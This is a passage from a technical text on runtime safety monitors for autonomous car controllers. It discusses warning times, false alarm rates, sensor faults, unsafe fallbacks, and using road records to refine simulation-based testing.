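
The warning times include only collisions that the monitor detected with three warnings in a row. Because the data contain about 20 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent means about one false alarm frame per second on average. In the highway scenario, four out of five flagged frames were safe. Requiring more consecutive warnings makes the monitor miss more collisions. It detected 81.3 per cent of highway collisions when a single warning was enough, and 34.7 per cent when ten in a row were necessary.

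The warning may also come too late. At 25 m/s, the car travels 58 m in 2.31 s. If the obstacle is stationary and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the car has to brake at 6.2 m/s², twice the limit in the running example. Cheng and colleagues took the three-second horizon from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and they caution that it does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

Some requirements allow longer warning times. *ProbGuard* (2025) reports average warning times of up to 15.84 s and 13.41 s for traffic rule violations in two Apollo scenarios. These times mean little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that always warns would have the longest warning time.

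### Late detection, missing measurements and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor can reject a bad command before it reaches the actuators, but it can detect physical effects only in later measurements, and by then, as Mitsch and Platzer write, "there is no way of reverting time". If the wheels briefly exceed the steering rate limit between two samples, the violation is over before the monitor can respond.

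Mitsch and Platzer's guarantees for a proved monitor hold only if every sensor stays within its stated error. If the monitor and the network share a sensor, one fault can affect both. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk in their rover by using only laser distance measurements for the monitor and fallback, while the network's side also had a camera. A failure of the laser scanner would still affect both sides.

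The fallback can cause violations too. All three violations in Jäger and colleagues' tests with a 0.5 s prediction occurred in a setup with two fallbacks, when the faster one took over directly during a recovery. In a car, full braking may avoid the lorry ahead but exceed the 3 m/s² limit or cause a collision from behind. The fallback therefore needs its own simulated runs and proofs, starting from the states in which the monitor will activate it. If it takes over at the edge of the lane, runs that start in the centre provide little evidence of how it will behave.

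### Using road records to revise the tests

When a monitor triggers, the car should save the sensor data, commands, achieved values and software version from several seconds before and after the event. Engineers can then rebuild the event in the simulator and compare the simulated margins with the real ones. If the simulated car stays within a limit that the real car broke, the simulator needs correcting first. If both cars break it, engineers can vary the speed, gap and road curvature to find the range of conditions in which this happens.

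The rebuilt event belongs in a fixed set of tests that every new controller version must pass, separate from the random sample. Testers can also use road records to improve the distribution from which they draw the random runs. Suppose a lane marking vanishes in 1 of 5,000 simulated one-minute runs but in 12 of 10,000 recorded minutes on the road. The event is then six times as common on the road as in the simulation, so the bound from the old runs could be six times too low. Testers should correct the simulated frequency and draw new runs.

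Records of alarms alone are not enough, because they leave out the violations that the monitor missed. The car should also save a random sample of ordinary driving. The checker for recorded runs can search this sample more thoroughly than an online monitor could, because it has no deadline and can use measurements taken after the moment being checked.

Cheng and colleagues automated a similar loop with simulated records. Their program looked for scenarios in which the monitor gave false alarms or missed collisions, ran variations of them along with new random scenarios, and retrained the monitor on the results. After five rounds of ten scenarios, the monitor caught 53.9 per cent of unsafe highway frames, up from 47.0 per cent, at the 5 per cent false alarm setting. Using only new random scenarios raised the share to 51.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from having more data.

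Physical tests can also show that a requirement needs revision. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris, whose runtime monitors detected injected faults. Tests on the physical arm revealed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. For a car, tests might similarly show that the steering rate limit is correct but the requirement does not specify what should happen when the speed sensor fails. The revised requirement then needs a new formula in the checker and new simulated runs that include the failure.
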